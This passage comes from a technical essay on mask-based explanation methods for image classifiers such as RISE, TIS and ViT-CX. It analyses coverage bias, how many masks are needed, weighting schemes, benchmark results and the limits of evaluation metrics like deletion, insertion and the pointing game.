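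*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* deliberately varies the size. LIME shows each superpixel with probability 0.5, so an image with 50 superpixels nearly always has between 15 and 35 visible. In a photograph of a hyena, the scores varied less as the number of superpixels rose from 50 to 200, and the explanation became increasingly confused. The proposed remedy makes every size from 0 to $k$ equally likely, where $k$ is the number of superpixels, and multiplies the weight of a mask showing $i$ of them by

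$$\frac{(k+1)\binom{k}{i}}{2^k}.$$

This factor is the probability of that size under LIME's usual sampling divided by its probability under the new scheme. For 50 superpixels, it is 5.7 for a mask that shows 25 and about one ten-millionth for a mask that shows 5. The rare masks that the scheme was meant to supply therefore have almost no influence, and by this factor alone 1,000 masks are equivalent to only about 250 equally weighted ones. The paper nevertheless reports better explanations. The scheme balances mask sizes but leaves the coverage of individual superpixels to chance.

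A window that stays inside the image rarely reaches the corners. Letting it extend past the edge solves this. With a 64 by 64 window and steps of 8 pixels, the number of positions rises from 441 to 1,225, and 64 of them cover each pixel. But windows near the edge show less of the image, which may lower the scores there. If the window instead wraps around to the opposite side, 784 positions are enough and its size stays constant, although some masks then show pieces from opposite edges.

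Sakowicz's irregular polygons had a similar problem. Cells at the edge could extend to infinity, and the software couldn't draw infinite cells, so parts of the border would have been left out of every mask. Sakowicz placed four extra pairs of points well outside the image so that finite cells always covered the whole image.

### How many masks are enough

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older CNN, and 8,000 for ResNet50. They chose these numbers empirically and give no rule for other models. TIS uses 1,024 masks, though Englebert and colleagues report good results with as few as 128 and little gain beyond 1,024. The clustering in *ViT-CX* leaves an average of 63 masks for ViT-B, 70 for DeiT-B and 95 for Swin-B.

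Coverage bias can account for a large part of the number that RISE needs. Suppose the image has 49 independent cells and the score is again $0.80 + 0.15\,M(B)$, with $p = 0.5$. Chance will give some of the 48 irrelevant cells a positive value, and the highest will typically be about 2.2 standard deviations above zero. To keep it below half of B's effect, a program needs roughly

- 2,700 masks with the nominal formula,
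- 40 masks, or 20 pairs, with complements,
- 20 independent masks with centred scores.

Real images need more, because many regions affect the score. With 20 equally important cells, even centred scores require several hundred masks.

A fine grid needs more masks than a coarse one because each cell changes the score less and there are more irrelevant cells that could rank high by chance. Sakowicz estimates that a coarse grid needs about 300 masks and a fine one needs thousands or tens of thousands. The RISE paper's argument for coarse grids relies instead on the number of possible masks, which doesn't in itself affect the error of an average.

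Sakowicz also measured how quickly RISE maps converge, using ResNet50 and 200 ImageNet photographs. The table gives averages over eight settings for the 142 photographs with a single object. Similarity is the structural similarity index between maps from independent runs, which is 1 for identical maps.

| Masks | Similarity between runs | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
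| 100 | 0.957 | 0.125 | 0.616 | 75.9% |
| 250 | 0.982 | 0.111 | 0.639 | 83.1% |
| 500 | 0.991 | 0.105 | 0.651 | 83.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.098 | 0.661 | 85.3% |
| 4,000 | 0.999 | 0.091 | 0.670 | 86.6% |

Pointing game results still improve by more than ten percentage points after the similarity reaches 0.957 at 100 masks. The gap between the similarity and 1 is inversely proportional to the number of masks, falling from 0.043 at 100 masks to 0.0043 at 1,000. This gap behaves like a squared error, so the error itself falls only by a factor of about three.

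Fast convergence does not guarantee a good map either. Sakowicz found that maps converge sooner when masks show more of the image, but that the maps are worse. When $p = 1$, every mask shows the whole image, so the first mask already produces the final map, which is completely flat.

Masks that hide the whole image waste model runs. On a 3 by 3 grid with $p = 0.1$, about 38% of RISE's masks are blank. Replacing them made the maps converge faster, especially at the start. With 49 cells and $p = 0.5$, blank masks almost never occur.

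The number of masks largely determines the running time. Xie and colleagues timed their method on DeiT-B with an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card:

| Masks | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| About 70, after clustering | 1.15 |
| 768, without clustering | 8.23 |
| 5,000 random | 77.78 |

Leaving out the division by coverage saved only 0.03 seconds, well within the variation between images. Xie and colleagues therefore consider adding masks an inefficient way to correct coverage bias. When the masks come from feature maps, a program also can't add more once it has used all 768.

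### Masks that depend on earlier scores

Random masks spend many model runs on background. Petsiuk and colleagues left more intelligent sampling to future work, and several later methods concentrate on regions that already look important. Vasu and Long (2019), in *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations*, describe one called IASSA:

1. Slide a window of 45 by 45 pixels over the image in steps of 8 and compute a map with the RISE formula.
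2. Adjust the map using features from a pretrained network.
3. Keep the region where the adjusted map exceeds 0.3.
4. Draw new masks in that region, usually with a smaller window, and compute the next map.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, up to 25 times in all.

Coverage now depends on earlier scores, so an early error can become permanent. Suppose D is the only pixel that matters and a program starts with the five-mask sample. The raw sums are 1.60 for A and B, 3.35 for C, and only 0.95 for D, because only one mask shows D. After rescaling, D's score is 0, which is below the threshold. Under these equations, D then gets no more masks, so its next raw sum is zero and it can never rise above the threshold.

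A gentler scheme that never excludes a pixel still distorts the map. Return to the model in which only B matters, and suppose that half the masks come from a first round with $p = 0.5$. In the second round, the program shows A and B with probability 0.9 and C and D with probability 0.1, because A happened to look important along with B. The expected results are:

| Pixel | Coverage | Raw sum ÷ number of masks | Coverage division | Inverse-probability weights |
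|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.640 | 0.914 | 0.875 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.665 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.266 | 0.885 | 0.875 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.266 | 0.885 | 0.875 |

The raw sum makes A look almost as important as B. Dividing by coverage removes most of the error, but A still scores higher than C and D because most of the masks that show A come from the second round, where the masks nearly always show B too.

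The last column weights each mask by the inverse of its sampling probability. Let $P_0(m)$ be the probability of mask $m$ under the original design and $P_i(m)$ its probability when the program drew mask $i$. The corrected average is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, f_i\, M_i(x)}{\sum_i w_i\, M_i(x)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{P_0(M_i)}{P_i(M_i)}.$$

A mask that the search made ten times as likely counts a tenth as much. Whatever the earlier scores were, the expected contribution of the next mask to the numerator is

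$$\sum_m P_i(m)\,\frac{P_0(m)}{P_i(m)}\,f(I \odot m)\,m(x) = \sum_m P_0(m)\,f(I \odot m)\,m(x),$$

which is the same as under the original design. This requires $P_i(m)$ to be positive for every mask that the original design could produce, so a hard threshold like IASSA's rules it out.

The weights can also vary widely. In the second round of the example, mask 1100 has a weight of 0.095 and mask 0011 has a weight of 625. With 49 cells, even a mild preference, such as showing each cell with probability 0.6 or 0.4 instead of 0.5, reduces the effective number of masks to about a seventh of the actual number.

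A safer version divides $P_0$ by the average of the probabilities in the two rounds, which keeps every weight at or below 2 when the rounds are equally large. But most second-round masks then get weights near zero and contribute little. The RISE average is defined over evenly random masks, so masks concentrated on one region provide little information about it.

Computing the visible-minus-hidden difference separately in each round and then averaging the results may be better. In the example, A, C and D would have an expected value of zero in both rounds. However, the rounds measure effects in different surroundings, so when pixels interact, the combined value is no longer a Banzhaf value.

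None of the published methods considered here weights its masks by inverse probability. Vasu and Long reuse the RISE formula in every round, without a term to account for how the search changed each mask's probability.

BOREx avoids the problem by using a statistical model to estimate a value for each location and square size, so testing the same place repeatedly makes the estimate more certain without adding to it. The final map averages over the square sizes, weighting each by one over its area to favour small squares. These weights don't depend on how often the search chose each size.

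In regions that BOREx never tests, however, the map depends on the starting map and on nearby tests, so a coverage error in a starting map from RISE can remain in BOREx's map. In one example from Kikuchi and colleagues, a photograph of an aeroplane, RISE gave the ground a high value, and BOREx's map still highlighted the ground as well as the aeroplane.

The search needs few model runs. Each iteration takes two, one for a square and one for its complement, so 50 iterations take 100. In tests that started from RISE maps made with 100 masks, going from 10 to 50 iterations improved insertion, deletion and agreement with the annotated objects. Going from 50 to 80 further improved deletion and agreement, but not insertion. The optimization took an average of 9.3 seconds per image, and each iteration tends to take longer than the last because the statistical model has more observations to fit.

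## What experiments show about the corrections

Xie and colleagues ran the most direct test of coverage division. Their experiments use 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In this test, they explained DeiT-B with about 70 merged feature masks per image and switched the division and the noise-adjusted score on and off separately, giving four versions of the method.

| Score | Coverage division | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
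|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 0.339 | 0.686 | 67.56% |
| Plain | Yes | 0.281 | 0.742 | 77.78% |
| Noise-adjusted | No | 0.303 | 0.727 | 74.37% |
| Noise-adjusted | Yes | 0.211 | 0.802 | 86.93% |

The division improved all three measures for both scores. Xie and colleagues give no error margins, but on 2,000 images the standard error of an accuracy near 74% is about one percentage point, so gains of 10 and 13 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

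Together, the two corrections lower the deletion score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with using neither, the division alone lowers it by 0.058 and the noise adjustment alone by 0.036, but using both lowers it by 0.128. This makes sense if they correct different parts of the raw sum. The noise adjustment makes the score deviations more informative, but those deviations hardly show in the map until the division removes the coverage part.

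Random masks performed much worse than feature masks when both used the division and the adjusted score. With 5,000 random masks, deletion was 0.323, insertion 0.734 and pointing accuracy 75.12%. These figures are close to those for feature masks without the division, so most of the advantage of feature masks in this experiment depended on correcting for coverage.

*Score-CAM*, which doesn't merge its feature maps or divide by coverage, did worse still, with 0.439, 0.576 and 50.12%. Merging made little difference once the division was in place, as using all 768 masks without merging gave 0.232, 0.810 and 85.52%. Merging may mainly remove some of the unequal coverage that the division would remove anyway. *Score-CAM* also differs in other details, so the comparison is only suggestive.

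### Why the result doesn't carry over to random masks

Xie and colleagues tested random masks only with the division, so their experiment can't show how the division affects RISE. The effect is probably smaller than with feature masks, which tend to cover the same pixels, whereas random masks cover all pixels evenly apart from chance. With 5,000 binary masks at $p = 0.5$, a pixel's coverage typically differs from 0.5 by 0.007, or 1.4%. At a mean score of 0.9, that shifts the pixel's RISE value by about 0.013. The division should therefore make little difference except on images where the real differences between pixels are about that small.

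RISE itself can't supply the missing comparison, because the random masks with division differed from it in both the division and the noise-adjusted score. On DeiT-B, RISE had a deletion score of 0.366, an insertion score of 0.759 and a pointing accuracy of 71.84%. The random masks with division did better on deletion and pointing but worse on insertion. A proper test would only need a second map made from the scores already collected, with no more model runs.

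The full method also had higher pointing accuracy than RISE on ViT-B (86.42% against 73.30%) and Swin-B (92.31% against 75.07%). Xie and colleagues report the separate effect of the division only for DeiT-B.

### Transformer Input Sampling

Englebert and colleagues tested TIS, which also divides by coverage, on 5,000 ImageNet images of their own. For the pointing game they kept only the 2,108 images whose object box covered no more than half the picture. Their benchmark includes ViT-CX and RISE, so it can serve as a check on the earlier results. These are the figures for DeiT-B, with black as the fill in the second paper:

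| Source of the results | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ViT-CX | 0.211 | 0.802 | 86.9% |
| Xie and colleagues | RISE | 0.366 | 0.759 | 71.8% |
| Englebert and colleagues | TIS | 0.15 | 0.57 | 82.5% |
| Englebert and colleagues | ViT-CX | 0.20 | 0.51 | 70.0% |
| Englebert and colleagues | RISE | 0.25 | 0.55 | 76.6% |

TIS beat RISE on every measure here, but how much of that gain came from dividing by coverage is unknown, because TIS also takes its masks from the transformer's activations and drops hidden patches instead of blacking them out. Englebert and colleagues write that the division can improve the map, but they report no results without it. They refer readers to their supplement for the choice of mask number and the share of patches to keep, and they mention no test of the division there.

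The results for ViT-CX are harder to explain. In its own paper, it leads RISE by 15 points in the pointing game, but in the comparison by Englebert and colleagues it trails by nearly seven. It also loses its lead on insertion. Englebert and colleagues used the code that Xie and colleagues released, so a faulty reimplementation seems unlikely. The sampled images differ, and the trained weights may too, but a random sample of thousands shouldn't change an accuracy by 17 points. That difference is larger than the effect of coverage division in the original experiment.

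This makes a difference between papers weak evidence about a combining step, but it doesn't undermine the original comparison, in which the same team ran all four versions on the same model. The published figures for ViT-CX on ViT-B can't help settle the matter, because the insertion and deletion scores don't match the differences printed beside them.

### Debiased RISE

There is less evidence for subtracting the hidden average. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* supports it only with example images in which the background comes out close to zero. The paper's only table of scores evaluates the version with coloured masks instead.

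Hatakeyama and colleagues changed the deletion measure for that table. For each pixel, their program finds the colour whose mask lowers the score most. It then removes the most sensitive pixels first, painting each one in the colour found for it. Lower scores are better.

| Images | Network | LIME | RISE | Coloured masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 0.1324 | 0.0664 | 0.0270 |
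| Traffic signs | ResNet50 | 0.1294 | 0.0627 | 0.0204 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 0.1146 | 0.1046 | 0.0980 |

On traffic signs the gain is large, a factor of three for ResNet50. But LIME and RISE give no information about colour, so they can't be used to choose a damaging fill colour. Even with the same order of removal, painting a red sign blue could confuse the network faster than painting it black. On ImageNet, where colour matters less, the improvement is 6%. Hatakeyama and colleagues report no results for the coloured masks without the subtraction.

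An ordinary deletion test of debiased RISE would have been pointless, because the nominal formula keeps RISE's ranking.

The situation is different for masks with unequal coverage, provided the program uses observed averages. Let $\bar R(x)$ be the coverage-divided average, $\mu$ the mean score and $\bar\Delta(x)$ the observed visible-minus-hidden difference. Since $\mu$ is the average of the visible and hidden means, weighted by coverage,

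$$\bar R(x) - \mu = \big(1 - \rho(x)\big)\,\bar\Delta(x).$$

A pixel that 90% of the masks show therefore stands out in the coverage-divided map by only a tenth of its difference, while one that 10% of them show stands out by nine-tenths. Dividing by coverage keeps irrelevant pixels at the same level, but it understates the importance of relevant pixels that are nearly always visible. Subtracting the hidden average could therefore change the ranking and the metrics on feature masks. Xie and colleagues didn't test this variant, although it would need only the masks and scores they already had.

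### What the metrics can detect

On the five-mask sample, the usual measures distinguish the raw sum from the four corrections but not the corrections from one another. The raw sum ranks the pixels C, B, A, D, which puts the wrong pixel first. Removing or inserting pixels one at a time in that order gives a deletion score of 0.856 and an insertion score of 0.894. Coverage division, observed averages, centring and regression all correctly put B first, and all score 0.819 for deletion and 0.931 for insertion. Only regression gives the other three pixels their true value of zero.

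A measure can also leave much of the ranking untested. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) classifies metrics by the part of the map they evaluate. Its version of deletion removes at most the top 15% of pixels, so it doesn't test the rest. Removing the *least* important pixels first tests the bottom of the ranking. This would be useful for detecting coverage bias, because a raw sum tends to place rarely shown pixels there whether or not they matter.

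Some measures use the values themselves. The table below shows several of them for the exact maps of the four-pixel model. The RISE map is 0.875, 0.95, 0.875, 0.875, and subtracting the hidden average gives 0, 0.15, 0, 0.

| Measure | RISE | Visible minus hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| Insertion | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit |
| Share of total importance on B | 0.27 | 1 |
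| Sparseness (Gini index) | 0.016 | 0.75 |
| Relative change if B's effect rises from 0.15 to 0.17 | 0.015 | 0.13 |

A map can't score higher in the first three rows by correctly giving irrelevant pixels zero importance. The fourth row uses the idea behind the energy-based pointing game, which measures the share of a map's importance that falls inside the object's outline. RISE ranks the pixels perfectly but scores barely above the 0.25 that a completely flat map gets in this row. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for a flat map towards 1 for a map concentrated on few pixels, shows the same contrast.

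The last row shows the opposite effect. Max-sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, and common implementations divide this by the size of the original map. RISE's background makes that divisor large, so the map looks stable. Removing the background makes the same explanation look nine times as sensitive. This may partly explain why RISE had by far the lowest sensitivity in Englebert and colleagues' tests, 0.011 on DeiT-B against 0.162 for TIS. Smooth random masks probably contribute too.

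Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 before the test removes these differences, since both maps in the table become 0, 1, 0, 0. But if any pixel has a negative effect, rescaling also gives a nonzero value to pixels that were correctly scored zero. If B raises the score by 0.15 and D lowers it by 0.10, for example, rescaling sets D to 0 and the irrelevant pixels to 0.4. Taking absolute values first keeps the irrelevant pixels at zero but makes D look like support for the class.

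In an example from Englebert and colleagues, a model gave a photograph of a bird a probability of 0.998 for "bald eagle" and 0.0004 for "kite", the correct label. The TIS map for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, and the map for "kite" highlighted the background. They interpret this as a sign that the method is class-specific. But the bird probably lowers the probability of "kite" because it looks so much like an eagle, in which case the background is bright only by comparison. A map with a fixed zero would show the bird as negative and the background as neutral, which is easier to interpret correctly.

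Correlation-based measures can also be very noisy. Like μFidelity, the faithfulness correlation compares the drop in score from hiding random sets of pixels with each set's total importance, so a constant background does not affect it if the sets have equal size. Nishankar and colleagues hid 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image, and used 20 sets per image. The mean correlations for all methods lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a test found no significant difference between methods ($p = 0.57$). The measure is essentially noise in this configuration, since the correlations for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is what 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would produce.

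### Unnatural test images

Deletion and insertion are open to an objection that applies to masking in general. Both score a map by the model's response to images with holes or pasted regions, which are unlike any in its training data. Gevaert and colleagues explain that masking can introduce sharp artefacts that lead the model to produce arbitrary outputs. A map may therefore get a low deletion score because removing the pixels it ranks highest creates artefacts that disrupt the model.

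Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, illustrates the concern. Its maps consist of scattered points, yet it had the best deletion scores in the benchmark of Englebert and colleagues. In one example, the network no longer recognised a bird after 50 removal steps, but a person still could, because the missing pixels were scattered across the whole picture. TIS took longer to lower the score, but it covered the bird.

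The fill also affects which method scores best. On ViT-B, Integrated Gradients had the best insertion score of all methods when the test began with a blurred image (0.69) and the worst when it began with a black one (0.16). *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports a similar reversal on maps of defects in semiconductor wafers. With zeros as the fill, a transformer explained by its attention weights had the best deletion score, 0.221. With blur, its score worsened to 0.693, and a CNN explained by Grad-CAM, which weights feature maps by their gradients, came first with 0.559.

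Researchers have answered the objection in several ways. Gevaert and colleagues stop after 15% of the pixels, before the image has changed too much. Englebert and colleagues report results for four fills, so readers can see whether a method's lead holds for all of them. TIS leads RISE with all four, on both networks and both measures. Wafer maps also have a natural fill, since zero already means "no die here".

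A more radical response is to retrain the model on images with the top pixels removed, a procedure called ROAR (Remove And Retrain). Because the new model is trained on images with holes, the holes should no longer be unfamiliar input. But Gevaert and colleagues point out that retraining changes what is being tested. The new model may rely on parts of the image that the original did not use, and the shape of a hole can itself reveal the class. ROAR thus measures which pixels carry information in the dataset. For judging a correction to an importance map, that seems to me less useful than an imperfect test of the original model.

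The objection is weaker against the experiment on coverage division, because the pointing game score improved along with the deletion and insertion scores. The pointing game tests the map on the original photograph, without further masking. It assumes that the model relies on the annotated object, but it is unlikely to fail in the same way as deletion and insertion.

### RISE's standing in 2018 and 2026

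RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018 with the divisor $N\,\mathbb{E}[M]$, had the best deletion and insertion scores in their comparison on both networks. For ResNet50, its deletion score was 0.108 and its insertion score was 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME and 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, RISE reached 87.3% with VGG16, while the best alternative reached 80.0%. With ResNet50 it reached 88.9%, slightly behind the 90.6% of an older method that used the network's internals.

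Benchmarks from 2026 give a more mixed picture:

| Benchmark | Divisor of the raw sum | RISE's results |
|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues | $N\,\mathbb{E}[M]$ | Most stable on average; mediocre at pointing |
| *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing*, wafer maps | $N$ | Best deletion and insertion on all four networks |
| *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing*, photographs of products | $N$ | Worse deletion than Grad-CAM on all three networks where that was the alternative |

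Nishankar and colleagues explained the same 1,000 images on eight networks. RISE's pointing accuracy was 82% on ResNet50, tied for the lowest of the eleven methods that apply to it, and 73% on ViT-B/16. A random point hits the object's box 61% of the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. On a measure that tracks the score as pixels are removed, RISE came first on three of the eight networks, but the differences between methods were not significant after correction for multiple tests. They applied the energy-based pointing game only to methods that use gradients or feature maps, which excludes RISE.

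RISE's sparseness in that benchmark was only 0.02 to 0.04. This is hard to reconcile with the stated procedure of rescaling every map to the range 0 to 1, since values spread evenly over that range have a Gini index of 0.33. The maps may still have contained the background level when sparseness was measured. If so, subtracting the hidden average would have raised RISE's sparseness considerably without changing what the map highlights.

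*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports deletion scores on wafer maps of 0.091 to 0.130 for RISE and 0.221 to 0.544 for the alternatives. It also reports results on product photographs from MVTec AD, a defect-detection dataset, where the networks only had to separate good items from defective ones. On these photographs, RISE's deletion scores were 0.886 for a ResNet and 0.938 for a DenseNet, compared with 0.413 and 0.671 for Grad-CAM. RISE did slightly better than Grad-CAM on insertion for two of the three networks.

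Coverage bias could be one cause of the poor deletion results. All the test images showed defective items, and a black patch on a product may itself look like a defect. Nearly every mask would then score high, and chance differences in coverage do the most damage when that happens. Finer mask grids didn't reliably help in the audit, which fits this explanation because smaller cells have smaller effects while the coverage noise per cell stays the same. This is still only a hypothesis, but dividing the existing sums by coverage would test it with almost no extra computation.

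Neither benchmark tests a correction. Gu and colleagues report that, among methods that rank every pixel or region, searches that build the ranking step by step now score highest on insertion and deletion. Such a search picks the region that raises the score most, which is nearly what the insertion test measures, so part of its lead on that test comes from how it is designed.

### A test with planted evidence

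Comparing the corrections properly requires images for which the correct importance map is known. The combining step receives only masks and scores, so the scores don't have to come from a neural network. A tester can score real masks with a formula whose effects are known, then compute every map from the same data.

Take four regions. Patches 1 and 2 each add 0.10 to a score that starts at 0.70. A neighbour of patch 2 has no effect but is in the same state as patch 2, visible or hidden, in 90% of the masks. The background has no effect either. Apart from the neighbour and patch 2, the regions are visible independently. With very many binary masks, the maps would be:

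| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Neighbour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| True effect | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw sum ÷ $N$ | 0.085 | 0.405 | 0.40 | 0.684 |
| Coverage division | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Visible minus hidden | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Centred sum ÷ $N$ | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Regression | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

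The raw sum ranks the background highest. Coverage division ranks the regions sensibly but makes patch 1 stand out more than patch 2. Centring and correlation make patch 2 stand out more, and they rank the neighbour above patch 1. The visible-minus-hidden difference gets everything right except the neighbour, which only regression separates from patch 2. Regression would look worse with few masks or with strong interactions, so the test should include both.

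The second stage uses a real network. Gevaert and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Yang and Kim that pastes objects into photographs of scenes and trains models to recognise either the object or the scene. They left it out of their comparison because it works only with that dataset. This restriction matters less when comparing ways of combining the same scores. A model trained to name the scene should largely ignore the pasted object, so the importance a method assigns to the object shows whether it gives zero where it should.

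However, the model may have learned to use an object that it should ignore. The tester can check by swapping one pasted object for another and recording the change in score. The swapped images look like the training data, so this check also avoids unnatural fills. Pasting one, four or seven copies of an object that the model does use would create different degrees of overdetermination, and placing a copy in the centre or a corner would change how often sliding windows cover it.

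For ordinary images without planted evidence, shuffling the scores is a partial substitute. The program reassigns the existing scores to the masks at random and recomputes the map. This breaks any real link between scores and pixels, so any remaining pattern comes from coverage and chance. If the shuffled map resembles the original, as it probably would for the raw sum of the dogsled photograph, the original reveals little about the model. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times also gives a noise level for each pixel, which can be compared with the pixel's original value. None of this requires running the model again.
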